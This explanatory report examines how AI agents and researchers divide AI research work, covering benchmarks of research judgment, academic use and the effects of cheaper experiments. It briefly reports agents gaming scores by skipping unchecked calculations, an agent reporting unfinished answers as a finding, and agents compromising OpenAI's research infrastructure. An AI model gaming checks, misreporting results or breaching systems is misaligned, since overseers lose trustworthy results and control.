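The alignment agents scored 97%, against 23% for the two human researchers. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. A long search by agents can therefore beat a short one by experts, at a price many research groups could afford. But if each researcher worked 40 hours in the week, the agents had ten times as many hours as the two combined, so the result does not show that they chose better experiments hour for hour.

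In a long search, luck can also look like improvement. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to the small language model from the learning-rate project, and none of them has an effect. The score still varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 bits per byte. On average, the best of the 100 will appear to improve the score by nearly 0.004, more than the new schedule seemed to gain. Running the most promising changes again with new seeds would expose the error and take little compute.

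Agents can also raise a score in ways that people did not intend. In the speed test, for example, an agent might skip a calculation that the correctness checks do not cover. Researchers who let agents choose every variant therefore have to put their effort into the checks and the score.

Later evidence suggests that the best models can choose experiments at least as well as human experts when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. The same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so that the models' own programming skill would not affect the results. A model could continue until it had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human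 attempt at each task as the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it could reach the expert's score with less than half as much computing, such as 17 hours of chip time instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

Sherburn also found that the multiplier of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The models' final scores did not accelerate in the same way. Both results are possible if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. If an expert scores 70 after 20 hours and 72 after 40, a model that scores 72 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2 but a lead of only two points. A small improvement in the choice of experiments can therefore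 look large when Sherburn converts it into computing time. But a laboratory that is short of chips may care most about saving that time.

### How to read a result

Without a fixed score, an agent has to work out what a result means before it can choose the next step. Anthropic tested this skill on Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work off course. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which also saw how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

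Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the proposal from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Selecting only moments when the researcher went wrong favours the models. If a researcher and a model have equally good judgment, and each independently chooses badly at one moment in five, the model will still choose well at 80% of the moments when the researcher went wrong. The real moments were probably harder than average, so a model as good as the researchers might score below 80%. Even so, a score above 50% on this set is not evidence that a model has better judgment than a researcher.

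Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison, and it also checked 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' proposals in only about 20% of those cases. The two results allow a rough estimate for a whole session. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model with success rates of 64% on detours and 20% on strong decisions would have the better idea about 24% of the time. It would pass 50% only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

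Using a model as judge creates another difficulty, because the judge had evidence of how the researcher's choice turned out but had to predict the results of the alternative. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, and some might have led to longer detours. Some of the researchers' detours may also have been sensible at the time, such as spending an hour ruling out the most likely cause of a crash.

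The check on strong moments makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred Claude's proposals. But the researchers' choices in that set had already worked, so hindsight favoured them, and the check does not rule out such a preference.

The improvement between models is easier to trust than either percentage alone, because each model was tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, chance could move each figure by about eight points in either direction. The researchers also never saw the proposals, so they could not accept or reject them. The result supports asking an agent for a second opinion when an investigation is stuck, but it gives weaker support for letting the agent lead.

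*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Agents tried to answer the main research questions behind two AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to investigate the questions and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

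The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly abandoned those directions after trying them on low-quality or synthetic data, even though the data may have been the problem. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The agents' own automated reviews included many of the objections that the experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

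GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, where it set the token budget too low and reported the unfinished answers as a finding. In each case, an agent mistook a flaw in an experiment for a fact about what it was studying. A researcher who accepts such a conclusion may also accept everything the agent bases on it.

Two papers are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team was also already known for its position in the debate about self-improving AI, so it recruited collaborators with other views to reduce bias. They still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on their early conclusions. A researcher can tell a stuck agent to reconsider a direction it dropped, but this may not help an agent that has no better ideas.

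### Which question to pursue

Models can produce plausible research ideas but have trouble choosing among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's result by about ten percentage points.

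Agreement with researchers is a reasonable guide to whether they will accept a model's choices. If a model prefers the other proposal in 40% of cases where researchers are confident, they will often overrule it. Agreement doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a model would score lower for correctly preferring a proposal the researchers had underrated, and the researchers' ratings were also only predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, so the researchers were already choosing among a model's ideas.

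In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a snapshot of the scientific literature that ended in 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Hall and Myers (2026) found almost the opposite in political economy. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Different scoring may explain much of the conflict. *IdeaTaste* rewards proposals that resemble later publications, so a sound approach that nobody tried counts as a miss. Hall and Myers compared the models' proposals with one scholar's published work, so a new design could score higher. The two fields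 also differ in how quickly their methods change.

Liao and colleagues found that many academic scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose research directions but typically supply the specific question themselves.

### Execution and judgment at the laboratories

In its April 2026 report on the abilities and risks of Mythos Preview (the model's system card), Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up engineering work more than research judgment. Its later article, *When AI builds itself*, lists three parts of that judgment: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. One employee said that people usually have the ideas, and models then implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

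OpenAI described a similar arrangement in September, in which people are in charge of research priorities and final decisions about its models. In November, it still called people "central to AI development," Udinmwen reported.

METR's outside evaluation of Anthropic's research between August and October broadly supports these accounts. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

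Researchers may be beginning to accept more of the agents' own ideas. OpenAI researchers credited Codex with helping on insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so they had evidently accepted some of its ideas. Counting the ideas that agents proposed, and those that researchers tried and kept, would show more clearly how far acceptance has spread.

Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if models never learn to choose good questions, because most advances in AI are incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a laboratory can hand over much of the work by accepting agents' choices about code, faults and variants. Kirgis and colleagues think agents will bring quick gains where success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that these gains will lead to broad, explosive progress.

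The disagreement is largely about how much research people can turn into a search for a higher score. Anthropic's alignment project shows that they can do this with more kinds of research than one might expect, because its researchers turned a loosely defined safety problem into a single percentage for agents to improve. But the agents' method worked less well on production-scale models, so people still had to decide whether a high score on the original problem was useful elsewhere.

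## How do academic and small groups divide the work?

Academic researchers seem to divide their work with AI much as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic do. They usually bring the research question themselves and hand over much of the coding, analysis and writing. But they have less computing power, get new models later and have students to train, all of which affects what they can delegate.

There is also much less evidence about academic and small groups. OpenAI can count the tokens its researchers use, but a university usually has no such record, because its staff and students use several companies' tools and pay for them in different ways. Published papers reveal little about AI use. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann told *Nature* that few authors declare it. The available studies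 rely mostly on volunteers, and few separate machine learning from other fields.

### Who brings the question

For *Science at the Frontier*, Liao and colleagues classified the messages of 1,819 scientists in seven fields. All had joined a pilot programme in which OpenAI gave academics free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT, starting in July 2026. 智东西 reports that the messages came from ChatGPT's chat and work modes and from Codex, so they include some work with coding agents.

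Among these scientists, 68% used the tools to explore or refine research ideas. Three such messages were enough to count, a low threshold given that the average scientist sent about 320 messages in all. In 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked for improvements to an idea they already had. In another 35%, they asked for help with a specific question they supplied. They asked the AI to propose a question in only 23%, and the remaining 6% fit none of these categories.

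Scientists often asked the AI for proposals while exploring directions but typically supplied the specific question themselves. They brought the question or idea in about 71% of the messages about ideas. People made a similar share of planning decisions, 70%, in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, but the match is partly coincidental because that study counted decisions rather than messages. A scientist who asks for ten research questions and rejects them all adds one message to the AI's share, even though none of the questions affects the research. Liao told *Nature* that it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers.

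Liao and colleagues surveyed 251 participants across seven fields. Machine learning was not one of the fields, so most of its researchers probably count as computer scientists. The survey asked about a major discovery that would take ten years without AI. Among computer scientists, 28% expected AI to cut this to three years or less, compared with 22% of all respondents, 31% in mathematics and statistics, and 10% in engineering. If the respondents were spread evenly across the fields, 28% would be only about ten people. Their answers are also predictions about their field, so they don't show who does what today. How scientists in all fields handle research software may be a better guide to current practice. They asked for a clarification, check or revision after 34% of their software requests, close to the average for all tasks.

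All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Shan is an employee, Chatterji has posts at OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao is a paid contractor who is also at the University of California, Berkeley. Software labelled the messages, and the research team did not read them, to protect the scientists' privacy, so nobody could check the labels by hand. The participants had also signed up for an AI programme, so scientists who distrust AI are mostly missing. Those scientists probably do more of the work themselves.

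In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026): seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine at universities and five elsewhere. Fifteen drew a similar line between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal, that even experts with decades of experience have trouble recognising those few, and that models tend to learn what is typical instead of what is exceptional.

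University researchers were more likely than company researchers to expect fundamental obstacles to automating AI research, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Participants disagreed about why. One researcher who had left a frontier AI company said people inside these companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate. Some also noted that academics who firmly believe AI research can be automated tend to leave universities for these companies.

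These interviews were more about expectations than daily work, so they cannot show whether academics delegate less. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random.

### Papers with an AI as first author

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, asked for papers written mainly by AI and required authors to declare how much of the work AI had done. Its organisers described the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Of the 253 complete submissions, 64.3% were on AI and machine learning, and 78.8% of the authors with known affiliations were academics. The conference is therefore closer to academic machine learning than the ChatGPT study is, though its authors had set out to test how much AI could do.

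Agents4Science authors rated how much of the work people and AI did at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiment, analysing the data, and writing the paper. The ratings ran from A (people did at least 95% of the stage) through B (mostly people) and C (mostly AI) to D (AI did at least 95%). In *Paper Submissions*, the organisers combine each paper's ratings into a score out of 12 and list the result of an agent's audit of the paper's code.

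People did more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. This matches the pattern at the laboratories, even though the conference encouraged authors to let AI lead throughout.

The organisers accepted 48 papers. They reported the declarations as percentages of submitted and accepted papers, which convert to roughly these numbers:

| Declared division of work | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
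|---|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% of every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| AI did most of every stage, but less than 95% of at least one | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| People did most of at least one stage | 110 | 22 | 20% |

Papers with almost no human contribution did worst, but papers in which people led a stage did no better than those in which AI led every stage with some human help. This is narrower than what Bianchi and colleagues suggest, which is that better work tended to involve people more. The weaker result for papers with almost no human contribution could also be chance. If human involvement made no difference, the organisers would have accepted about 11 of the 59 papers in the top row, and luck alone would reduce this to seven or fewer roughly one time in ten.

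Other differences between the papers could explain the gap too. Authors who left everything to AI may have spent less time choosing a topic or deciding whether the result was worth submitting. Authors also had a reason to overstate how much the AI did, since the conference wanted AI-led work.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Three language models reviewed every paper, and human experts were asked to read only the 79 with the highest scores. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

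Many authors had not caught basic errors. An automated search found no match for at least one reference in about 56% of the submissions. Authors also complained of faulty code, exaggerated results and a lack of original ideas. The models they used are more than a year old, so today's agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### What academics hand over and how they check it

University researchers delegate many of the same coding tasks as laboratory staff. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts, each describing one task, from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Most tasks involved handling data, drawing charts, debugging, scientific computing or statistical analysis.

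Their checks were informal. More than half of the accounts mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or a review by another person. Running a program exposes crashes and some obvious errors, but it would not have exposed the leaked test questions in the mathematics-forum experiment described earlier, because that program ran without visible errors. A doctoral student may be the only person who ever opens a project's files, whereas Anthropic has an automated reviewer for every change to its shared code.

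Eisty also found no link between the checks people described and how confident they were in their evaluation. Their confidence was associated mainly with trust in the tool and in themselves. The accounts are short and voluntary, so some people may have run tests without mentioning them. Even so, a researcher's confidence in a result is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked it.

Outside coding, academics use AI for work that takes up less time at a company. In the ChatGPT study, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication made up 27%. More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban AI use in peer review.

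At OpenAI, by contrast, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output in January 2026. The difference is partly due to OpenAI counting tokens, because coding makes up a larger share of tokens than of messages.

Scientists also seem to delegate according to what AI does well. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used AI most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest. They may have learned from experience which requests succeed, or companies may have put more effort into improving their models at popular tasks.

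In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI tools for each stage of research and found a similar boundary. AI is reliable on structured tasks, especially when it can look up sources or use tools, but it remains fragile when the task calls for a new idea, a research-level experiment or scientific judgment. AI-generated ideas also often turn out worse once someone implements them, so a researcher who picks from a list of proposals may choose one that only reads best.

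### How one professor works with agents

In a January blog post, the AI professor Dettmers (2026) described eight months of work with agents, mainly Claude Code. Dettmers no longer writes much code and mostly uses agents for writing, including grant proposals and meta-reviews, which summarize reviewers' opinions of a paper.

Dettmers produced the post itself this way, by talking into a microphone while doing other things, having the speech transcribed, and using AI to turn the transcript into a post that matched a personal style. Dettmers then edited the result and added small details. A model produced more than 95% of the words, but the argument and examples came from Dettmers. Dettmers also recommends that agents write more than 90% of all code and text. Because that figure is advice rather than a measurement, it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure for merged code.

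Dettmers prefers to let agents work in short bursts and give feedback in between, because useful work often raises design decisions along the way. Agents left alone until they finish usually produce work that isn't good enough. Using agents to answer email failed because it saved too little time. Dettmers takes about a minute to read a message and 30 seconds to answer it. An agent's draft can save at most those 30 seconds, and Dettmers still has to read the message, then check the draft and perhaps correct it.

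Dettmers expects people to keep directing agents even if agents can eventually do every task. A group with a limited number of chips cannot run every possible experiment, so someone has to decide which ones matter most. This argument is strongest for small groups, which have the fewest chips. But it only shows that people need to set the priorities. A professor could tell an agent to use the month's computing time on whatever is most likely to make small models more accurate, and let it choose every experiment. Dettmers accepts that agents could make some of these choices, but thinks people will want to keep control when a lot is at stake for them.

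### Cheap tokens, scarce chips

A small group can sometimes afford far more agent work than its budget suggests. Dettmers spent about two hours building a system that gives students access to frontier-level models at around 1% of the usual API price, by sending ordinary requests through a service meant for coding agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use came to $2,400 at list prices, which would be $24 at this discount. The discount depends on one provider's pricing, and the provider could end it at any time.

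Fully automated systems can now produce a research paper for as little as $15, according to Kong and colleagues, though the papers have not consistently met the standards of major conferences and journals. Many academic groups are therefore limited less by the cost of generating text and code than by the cost of testing it. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

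How much computing power a group needs depends on what it studies. When Dettmers asked students whether they needed chips for their projects, they said no, because they were using cheap model access to generate evaluations and research directions. Projects that train models do need them. In another post that month, Dettmers (2026) described building SERA, an open coding agent, with a small amount of hardware that grew to 96 GPUs (training chips) only after a first breakthrough.

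The training runs in the learning-rate project described earlier took five minutes each. With one run per chip at a time, 96 GPUs could complete nearly 28,000 such runs a day, more than any small group could read. But 96 GPUs are far too few to train a frontier model, so an academic group can let agents try thousands of variants and still be unable to find out whether the best one helps at that scale.

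### Access to new models

People at OpenAI and Anthropic can use new models before the public does, so academics often work with older agents. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this gap to widen. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal if they could speed up AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason given for keeping a model internal was that releasing it would also help competitors. The second was that serving customers uses chips that the company could otherwise use for its own research.

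Academics get new models later than the laboratories do, which makes the laboratories' reports hard for them to test. If OpenAI's agents succeed more often after its researchers switch to an unreleased model, outsiders cannot repeat the work with that model until it is released. By then, OpenAI's researchers may be using a newer one.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced free access to its released frontier models for 200,000 researchers worldwide, as listed in OpenAI's *Science*. In the new round, the first 50,000 eligible applicants can each bring two collaborators, and all of them receive ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's ordinary paid subscription. This will help groups that could not pay for AI, but it does not give them chips for experiments or the unlimited agent use that OpenAI's own staff have.

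### Small codebases and private ideas

Large companies can also make better use of many agents at once. Dettmers points out that a big codebase contains many independent problems, such as bugs, new features and reviews, which separate agents can handle at the same time. Most other tasks do not divide so easily. A doctoral student with one model and one dataset may have to see today's result before choosing tomorrow's experiment, even with several agents available. This may partly explain why running several agents is much more common at OpenAI than elsewhere.

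Small groups can make agents more familiar with their code by training a model on it. Dettmers says the SERA method can train a 32-billion-parameter model on a group's private codebase in a couple of GPU-days, and that the trained model can match or beat its larger teacher model on that code. These claims come from a developer of the method, and a group would still need enough code to make the training worthwhile. But the training would help with a problem Anthropic's engineers described in 2025, which was that Claude often lacked background about their team's code.

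Academics who use a company's agent may be giving information to a competitor. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises a report in *Science* about two disputed cases. In one, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his and Levent Alpöge's extensive work with Codex could have contributed. OpenAI said it had investigated and ruled out their recent Codex activity as a source.

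Researchers outside the company have few ways to check such an answer. Those who worry can keep their best ideas out of the conversation and delegate only isolated pieces of code, or run an open model on their own computers. However, an agent that has not been told an experiment's purpose is less likely to detect a flaw in the design, and a small group's computers may not be able to run the strongest open models. Participants in OpenAI's academic programme have some protection, because OpenAI does not train its models on their data by default.

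### The duty to train students

When an adviser gives a task to an agent, a student may lose the chance to learn by doing it. Companies train junior staff too, but teaching is one of a university group's main purposes. The best way to divide the work for finishing a paper may therefore be the wrong way to train a first-year student.

Dettmers, a professor, builds tools with agents, and the students in the group use them. One tool finds related papers by analysing which papers cite one another. Its algorithm worked well, but the tool was awkward because students had to run a Python command and use a password to obtain an access key. Dettmers concluded that an ordinary website would have been better. Dettmers has also built shared software for scheduling jobs on a computing cluster and for analysing experiments, partly because a popular commercial tool seemed to bias how people interpreted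 their results.

Shared tools can also keep a group working together. Dettmers warns that if team members all use agents in their own way, their work may diverge. For example, three students might each have an agent write a script for the same test, then find that they cannot compare their results because the scripts mark answers slightly differently.

Dettmers's colleagues have suggested an agent that would imitate an adviser's feedback, so that students could get a first critique of an idea or draft at any hour without embarrassment. Dettmers had not built it by January 2026 and thought it should deal with structure and clarity, so that the adviser had more time for the research itself. Students would still need a person to question their results. In Eisty's survey, less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. A student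 who trusts an agent that much may not challenge a suspicious result, and in a small group the adviser may be the only other person who sees it.

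## Do cheap experiments change what researchers choose to study?

Coding agents reduce the work of running an experiment, which makes more ideas worth testing, particularly ideas that need little computing power. Researchers at Anthropic report running experiments they would once have skipped, and researchers at OpenAI run more experiments per person than before. There is less evidence that these researchers have changed the questions they pursue. Scientists in many fields report a shift towards safer questions, but coding agents are only one possible cause.

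### Which ideas become worth testing

An idea is worth testing if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose an idea would be worth $50,000 if it worked, and testing it takes $2,000 of a researcher's coding time and $500 of computing. The test is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%, because 5% of $50,000 is $2,500. If an agent cuts the coding cost to $300, including the researcher's time to instruct it and check its work, the threshold falls to 1.6%.

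A second idea would be worth just as much but needs a $20,000 training run. The agent saves the same $1,700 on coding, but the threshold falls only from 44% to about 41%.

| | Small idea ($500 of computing) | Large idea ($20,000 of computing) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding by hand ($2,000) | 5% | 44% |
| Coding with an agent ($300) | 1.6% | 41% |
| Free coding | 1% | 40% |
| Coding with an agent, and computing costs twice as much | 2.6% | 81% |

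Even effortless coding would do little to help researchers test ideas that need large experiments. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, giving a company 900 times as much mental labour. Forethought concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of it.

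Agents make more ideas worth testing, but they don't add chips. Researchers in a laboratory therefore compete for the same machines, and each experiment displaces a more valuable one than before. If this doubles the effective cost of computing, as in the bottom row of the table, the large idea needs an 81% chance of success, almost twice what it needed when people wrote the code. Agents could therefore prevent some large experiments that researchers would previously have run.

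An agent can also make a large idea worth pursuing by making a small trial of it affordable. Suppose the idea has a 30% chance of success, which is too low to justify the full test. The researcher first uses an agent to run a small trial for $800. Every idea that would work at full size passes the trial, and so do half of those that would not. An idea that passes has a 46% chance of success, which is enough to justify the full test. On average, this two-step plan gains about $1,000, but it would lose $1,800 with hand-written code.

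Researchers who run more small experiments may therefore still be working on large questions. But this depends on small trials predicting what happens at full size, and some gains on small models disappear on larger ones.

### Experiments that researchers used to skip

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what staff at Anthropic told METR during its assessment of the company. One researcher recalled that some experiments used to go undone because coding a single idea could take one or two days. With AI's help, the researchers now try many more. The threshold example predicts this change for small ideas. However, this is one person's account, and another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason research had sped up. More staff would also let a laboratory run experiments it used to skip.

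When Anthropic asked its employees in August 2025, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, so roughly 16% of all their work was work they would not otherwise have done.

Only some of this additional work could have changed what employees studied. They mentioned scaling up projects and doing exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand, both of which can lead to new findings. They also mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation and tests, which mostly support research already under way. Anthropic did not break down the 27% by type of work.

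The question is also hard to answer accurately, because people have to imagine a year without the tool. In its report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) warns against relying on such answers. In METR's early 2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. An employee who has just finished a dashboard may feel sure that it would never have been built without AI, and forget that a colleague was planning to build one.

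Usage data from Anthropic's pre-training team show that much of the team's use of Claude Code went into extra experiments. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that a team would otherwise have lacked the time or skill to do. The data show only that the experiments took place, so Anthropic had to infer that the team would not have run them by hand.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 followed growth in both computing power and the use of agents. Unlike cheaper coding, cheaper computing would mainly favor the large idea in the threshold example. Halving the cost of computing would lower the large idea's threshold from 44% to 24%, but the small idea's only from 5% to 4.5%. Coding and computing may both have become cheaper for OpenAI's researchers at the same time, so a higher count could include more large experiments as well as more small ones.

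The average also depends on who is counted. If agents allow an infrastructure engineer to run an experiment for the first time, that engineer becomes an active experimenter and probably lowers the average, which would then understate the growth in experiments. But a count of experiments also treats eighteen runs of one comparison, as in the learning-rate project, the same as tests of eighteen separate ideas. Researchers who use easier coding to repeat each test more carefully would raise the count without exploring anything new.

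### Whether researchers explore more widely

Some of the people Anthropic interviewed felt that cheap experiments do change what researchers choose to study. One researcher, who ran many copies of Claude at once, said this makes it possible to "test a bunch of different ideas". Another employee could now persist with tasks they would previously have given up on immediately, and a senior engineer thought the tools made junior engineers bolder in choosing projects.

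These people describe different kinds of exploration. The many copies of Claude were all working on one problem, so the researcher was trying more methods but not necessarily asking more questions. Persisting with a hard task can reduce the number of topics a person works on, because someone who gives up early moves on to something else. Only choosing bolder projects clearly changes what people study, and the engineer who described this was talking about other people.

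Academic scientists report something closer to wide exploration. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI had given them more insights from other fields. These insights would widen research if, for example, someone who studies how to train language models learned about a method from statistics. The effect would be smaller if that researcher applied the method to the same question as before.

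A field may explore fewer research directions even if each researcher in it considers more. Suppose ten researchers each read different papers and consider two directions, for up to twenty in total. If they all instead ask the same model for suggestions and it gives them much the same five, each researcher considers more directions than before, but the group considers only about five. This could matter in practice, since Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose directions.

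Codreanu and colleagues mention a related concern from earlier literature that models optimised on existing papers may steer researchers towards well-known, incremental work and away from risky ideas with a high potential reward. They add that there is so far little empirical evidence about such effects. Surveys of individuals are a poor way to get it, because respondents can't see whether colleagues elsewhere received the same suggestions. Comparing the topics of many papers or project proposals would be more informative.

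### Safer and more easily scored questions

The scientists in the same survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. This is compatible with their reports of more insights from other fields, because a scientist can borrow an unfamiliar method to answer a question that is almost certain to produce a publishable result.

It is unclear how much coding agents contributed to the tilt, because the survey covered several kinds of AI. The scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. A specialised model makes one type of prediction, as AlphaFold 2 does for the shapes of proteins. It can draw scientists towards questions for which a model and enough training data exist. A coding agent is less restrictive, because it can write a program for a question that no specialised model covers. Evidence that older AI methods narrow research therefore does not show that agents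 do.

Scientists may also choose safer questions because they cannot test everything they think of. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu and colleagues think that as AI speeds up some stages of research, bottlenecks move to later ones, such as physical experiments and validation. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. The backlog would grow faster if they spent that time thinking of new hypotheses.

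A group's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while it tests more of them each month. If a group used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, but now thinks of twenty and tests twelve, its backlog grows by eight a month instead of two. It now tests 60% of its hypotheses instead of 80%, so its choice of which ones to test has more influence on what it learns.

A group with a long backlog can still pick its most ambitious ideas, but a scientist who needs a result before a grant ends has good reason to pick a test that will probably work. Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

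Machine-learning researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or a telescope to become available, and an agent can often run a small test within hours of someone thinking of it. Their backlog is more likely to consist of ideas that need many chips or results that nobody has had time to interpret. The survey covered many fields, so its averages could hide this difference.

Agents also save researchers much more time on some machine-learning questions than on others. If a program can score the results, an agent can try a hundred variants overnight without taking up a researcher's time. But if the question is whether a model gives good advice, and a person has to read fifty answers per variant at two minutes each, a hundred variants would take about 167 hours of reading, however quickly the agent wrote the code. A researcher could use a second model to judge the answers, but would then have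 to check whether its judgments were good.

Agents also reduce coding work unevenly. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, so an idea that needs changes to the serving code may still take nearly as much work as before. A researcher who favours ideas that have become quicker to test will drift towards problems that agents handle well, even without preferring easy questions. This drift could also make progress look broader than it is. For instance, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks.

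Some evidence suggests that people's choice of tasks follows what agents do well, but it doesn't cover their choice of topics. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, according to Business Science Daily. They may have chosen easier questions as a result, or they may have delegated the easy parts of a hard question and worked on the rest themselves. Records of sessions with Claude would look the same in both cases.

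A closer example is Dettmers's students, who used cheap access to models for projects that needed no extra chips. The cheap access may have drawn them to these projects, but students in a group with few chips might have avoided large training runs anyway.

### How OpenAI's research shifted in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has published a clearer example of researchers changing their work when some of it becomes harder to do, although the cause was a security restriction. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and began requiring higher-security environments for work with that model. Over the next week, the computing that researchers allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the amount they allocated to other models rose by 17.2%.

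According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers told the company they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use as planned.

Researchers can therefore redirect a lot of computing within a week when one kind of work becomes harder. It is less certain that they changed their research questions, since someone testing a training method on Astra might have tested the same method on a smaller model. The data cover only reinforcement-learning workloads, so they cannot show whether researchers used the time to write papers, plan new projects or study existing results.

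Safety work also took up more of some research that summer. From 20 July to 6 August, after the discovery that agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, tests of safety and security improvements accounted for most of the computing in Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments. OpenAI had paused this kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, so other experiments were using less computing. The share used by safety tests could therefore have risen sharply without any increase in safety testing. If they used 5 units of computing out of 100 before the pause and 5 out of 8 during it, their share would have gone from 5% to 63%.

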